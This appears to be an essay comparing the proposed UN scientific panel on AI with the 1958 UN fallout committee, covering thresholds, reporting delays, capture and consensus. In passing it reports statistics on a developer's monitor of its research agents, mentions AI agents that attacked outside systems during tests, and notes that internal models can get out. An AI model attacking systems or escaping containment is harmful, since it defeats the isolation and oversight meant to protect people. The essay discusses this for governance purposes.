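Anthropic runs a monitor that checks its research agents' actions before they happen. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. That share sounds negligible, but it amounts to more than 20,000 blocked decisions in a month. As with fallout in 1958, both figures are accurate but give opposite impressions. Neither shows how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones the monitor missed. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for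 automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a working group of the UN panel could agree on a definition of risk and propose thresholds for capabilities and risk. An agreed definition would help, but thresholds need more care because the fallout dispute showed how easily people read a limit as a promise of safety. UNSCEAR avoided some of this problem by leaving exposure limits to other bodies. If an AI panel does propose thresholds, it should explain whether each one marks a real change in the danger or is only a convenient point for governments to act.

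### Stating a consequence without a recommendation

The Committee's members could all accept that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit health, however much harm they thought fallout did. Fallout itself also had no benefits for them to weigh against that harm.

The statement "slowing AI development would benefit humanity" would not work in the same way, because AI does have benefits. According to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, AI systems have helped predict the structure of more than 200 million proteins, which could speed up the development of drugs and vaccines. A slowdown in one country might also let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. Scientists who agree completely about the dangers of AI could therefore still disagree about whether slowing its development would benefit humanity.

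A narrower statement has a better chance of being accepted. After the Hugging Face attack, a panel could write that "keeping AI agents isolated during tests will reduce the risk that they attack outside systems". Someone who thinks such agents are a nuisance and someone who fears a catastrophe could both accept that. Governments and companies could choose the means, as governments could in 1958. This wording would also fit the UN panel's non-prescriptive mandate better than the panel's own statement that agentic AI "demands action".

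The disadvantage of this kind of sentence is that people can satisfy it in unintended ways. The testing states eventually dealt with most of the contamination by moving their tests underground, where the arms race continued out of sight. If an AI panel wrote only about the risks of publicly released models, developers could respond by keeping their most capable models internal. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype, and in August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Underground tests usually keep their debris in the ground, but an internal model can still get out, so a panel would have to mention internal use explicitly.

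### What two and a half years would mean now

UNSCEAR finished its report 30 months after the General Assembly asked for it, and the physics of strontium-90 did not change in that time. The report's forecasts failed partly because governments later tested nuclear weapons so heavily.

AI assessors have to consider changes in the technology as well as what governments and companies will do. According to the UN panel's report, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The table shows how much that length would grow during different delays if that rate continued.

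| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the UN panel's first report) | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 12 months (a yearly report) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 30 months (UNSCEAR's first report) | 20 times | 180 times |
| 6 years (a climate panel cycle) | 1,250 times | 260,000 times |

The last row shows why few people want to copy the climate panel's timetable, though it is not a forecast, since nobody should expect the trend to hold for that long. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the climate panel's cycle at six to seven years and the biodiversity panel's at three. The UN panel on AI can publish briefs between its yearly reports, though these get less scientific scrutiny.

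When UNSCEAR published the secretariat's 1958 working paper, which its members had not had time to check, it made clear that they had not adopted it. This was a decent solution, and an AI panel could label its briefs in the same way, so that a minister knows whether three people or 40 have checked a number.

The United Nations also calls its AI panel an "early-warning system". UNSCEAR could give some early warning because debris stayed in the stratosphere before it fell, which let scientists estimate how much was still to come. CSET warns that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, may be difficult to detect or rule out before it happens. The closest AI equivalent to that debris is the models that companies are already using internally, but a panel that relies on published research will usually learn about those models last.

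Waiting for a report also does more harm when the technology moves as fast as AI. In early 1958 British ministers told Parliament to wait a few months for the UN report, and it is hard to show that this delayed a halt to nuclear testing. AI reports come out yearly, so a government never has to wait long for the next one, but it can always use the next one as a reason to postpone a decision.

### Proposals for an AI panel, and their critics

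Critics of proposals for an international inspectorate object that experts disagree about the risks of advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses this objection and concedes that scientists understand the risks of current systems fairly well but those of later generations less clearly. The objection is weak when applied to a scientific assessment, because experts also disagreed about fallout in 1955, and their disagreement was a reason to set up UNSCEAR.

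*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the international panels on climate, biodiversity and the ozone layer. It would assess possible dangerous uses as well as subjects such as how AI's benefits are distributed and how regulation affects innovation. The UN panel on AI has a similar purpose. According to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), the panel began as a recommendation from the Secretary-General's AI advisory body, and Costa Rica and Spain led the "arduous" negotiations over its terms.

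Others have argued for more than one report. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wanted the UN to publish broad reports every few years, with governments deeply involved, while a separate body assessed the risks of advanced AI every year. It warned that a purely scientist-led UN process could dilute the material on risk and lack the legitimacy that governments bring. The UN panel is fairly close to the design Carnegie advised against. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites similar advice from Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who recommended several complementary reports by different contributors. They also wanted the UN to cover AI's benefits so that more countries would take part.

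The fallout record gives some support for having several reports. The American and British scientists of 1956 disagreed about strontium-90, and the public learned more from the disagreement than it would have from a single compromise. But several reports help in this way only if the groups behind them are independent, and the Safety Report and the UN panel share Bengio and at least two other experts.

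#### Delay

Critics of the UN's approach doubt that it can be quick enough. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that representative international bodies that seek consensus are ill-suited to keep up with rapidly changing technologies. The recent dispute over the climate panel's next assessment supports this. The panel's member governments could not agree on a timetable, and Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, accused some of them of using delaying tactics. The institute feared that two of the assessment's three main parts would not be ready for the next worldwide review of climate action.

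UNSCEAR was also representative, and it still finished its report 18 days early. The General Assembly had set the deadline in 1955, so no member could hold it up by arguing about the date. The UN panel on AI has a yearly deadline, which gives it some of the same protection.

Broad membership can also improve the science, as it did when Japanese scientists drew UNSCEAR's attention to rice. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, by Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, studies the climate panel to help design a new panel on drug-resistant infections. It identifies meaningful participation by poorer countries as one of the two most relevant issues. An AI panel without members from those countries might never hear about problems such as a medical mistranslation in Tigrinya.

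#### Capture

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the climate panel's division of labour, in which separate groups build their own models and a central body compares the results. But they expected leading AI developers to have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks. They thought it would be hard to protect a panel from pressure by these developers without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation.

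UNSCEAR worked under political pressure. American diplomats reviewed its conclusion line by line before the scientists adopted it. The conclusion survived partly because the Soviet Union pushed in the opposite direction, for a demand to stop testing. AI companies compete with each other too, but mostly for customers and investors, and a mild report suits most of them. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a slower pace in September 2026, although they disagreed about how to achieve it.

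Governments can also damage a panel by leaving. In CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*, an observer says that when the United States refused to let its officials attend a climate panel meeting in 2025, the working group on reducing emissions lost its American co-chair and its support unit. The previous administration had promised the unit about $1.5 million a year. All three testing states were members of UNSCEAR, so none of them could easily disown its report. The United States did not nominate an adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, and a future American government could treat the report's findings as other people's opinions.

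#### False consensus

*Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the IPCC's climate reports "supposedly authoritative". Worry about official consensus is reasonable, since UNSCEAR's early reports badly underestimated the risk of solid tumours. A United Nations University brief on scientific consensus (2025) cites the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's argument that scientists mostly work within a shared framework until enough contrary evidence builds up. UNSCEAR's members had little contrary evidence because most of the tumours had not appeared yet.

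Defenders of AI panels reply that consensus doesn't require agreement on everything. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) makes this point explicitly and proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, lead the work of building consensus. The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* similarly recommends a forum for diverse views.

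UNSCEAR published its assumptions, so later scientists could find out which steps were wrong. That was probably more useful than its unanimity. Its footnotes on the rejected drafts were less useful, because they recorded how each country had voted but gave no scientific reasons. A reader could see that five members had opposed India's statement about the main source of contamination, but not whether any of them thought it was false. Members of the UN panel on AI serve as individuals, so they could sign a dissent and explain what evidence would change their minds.
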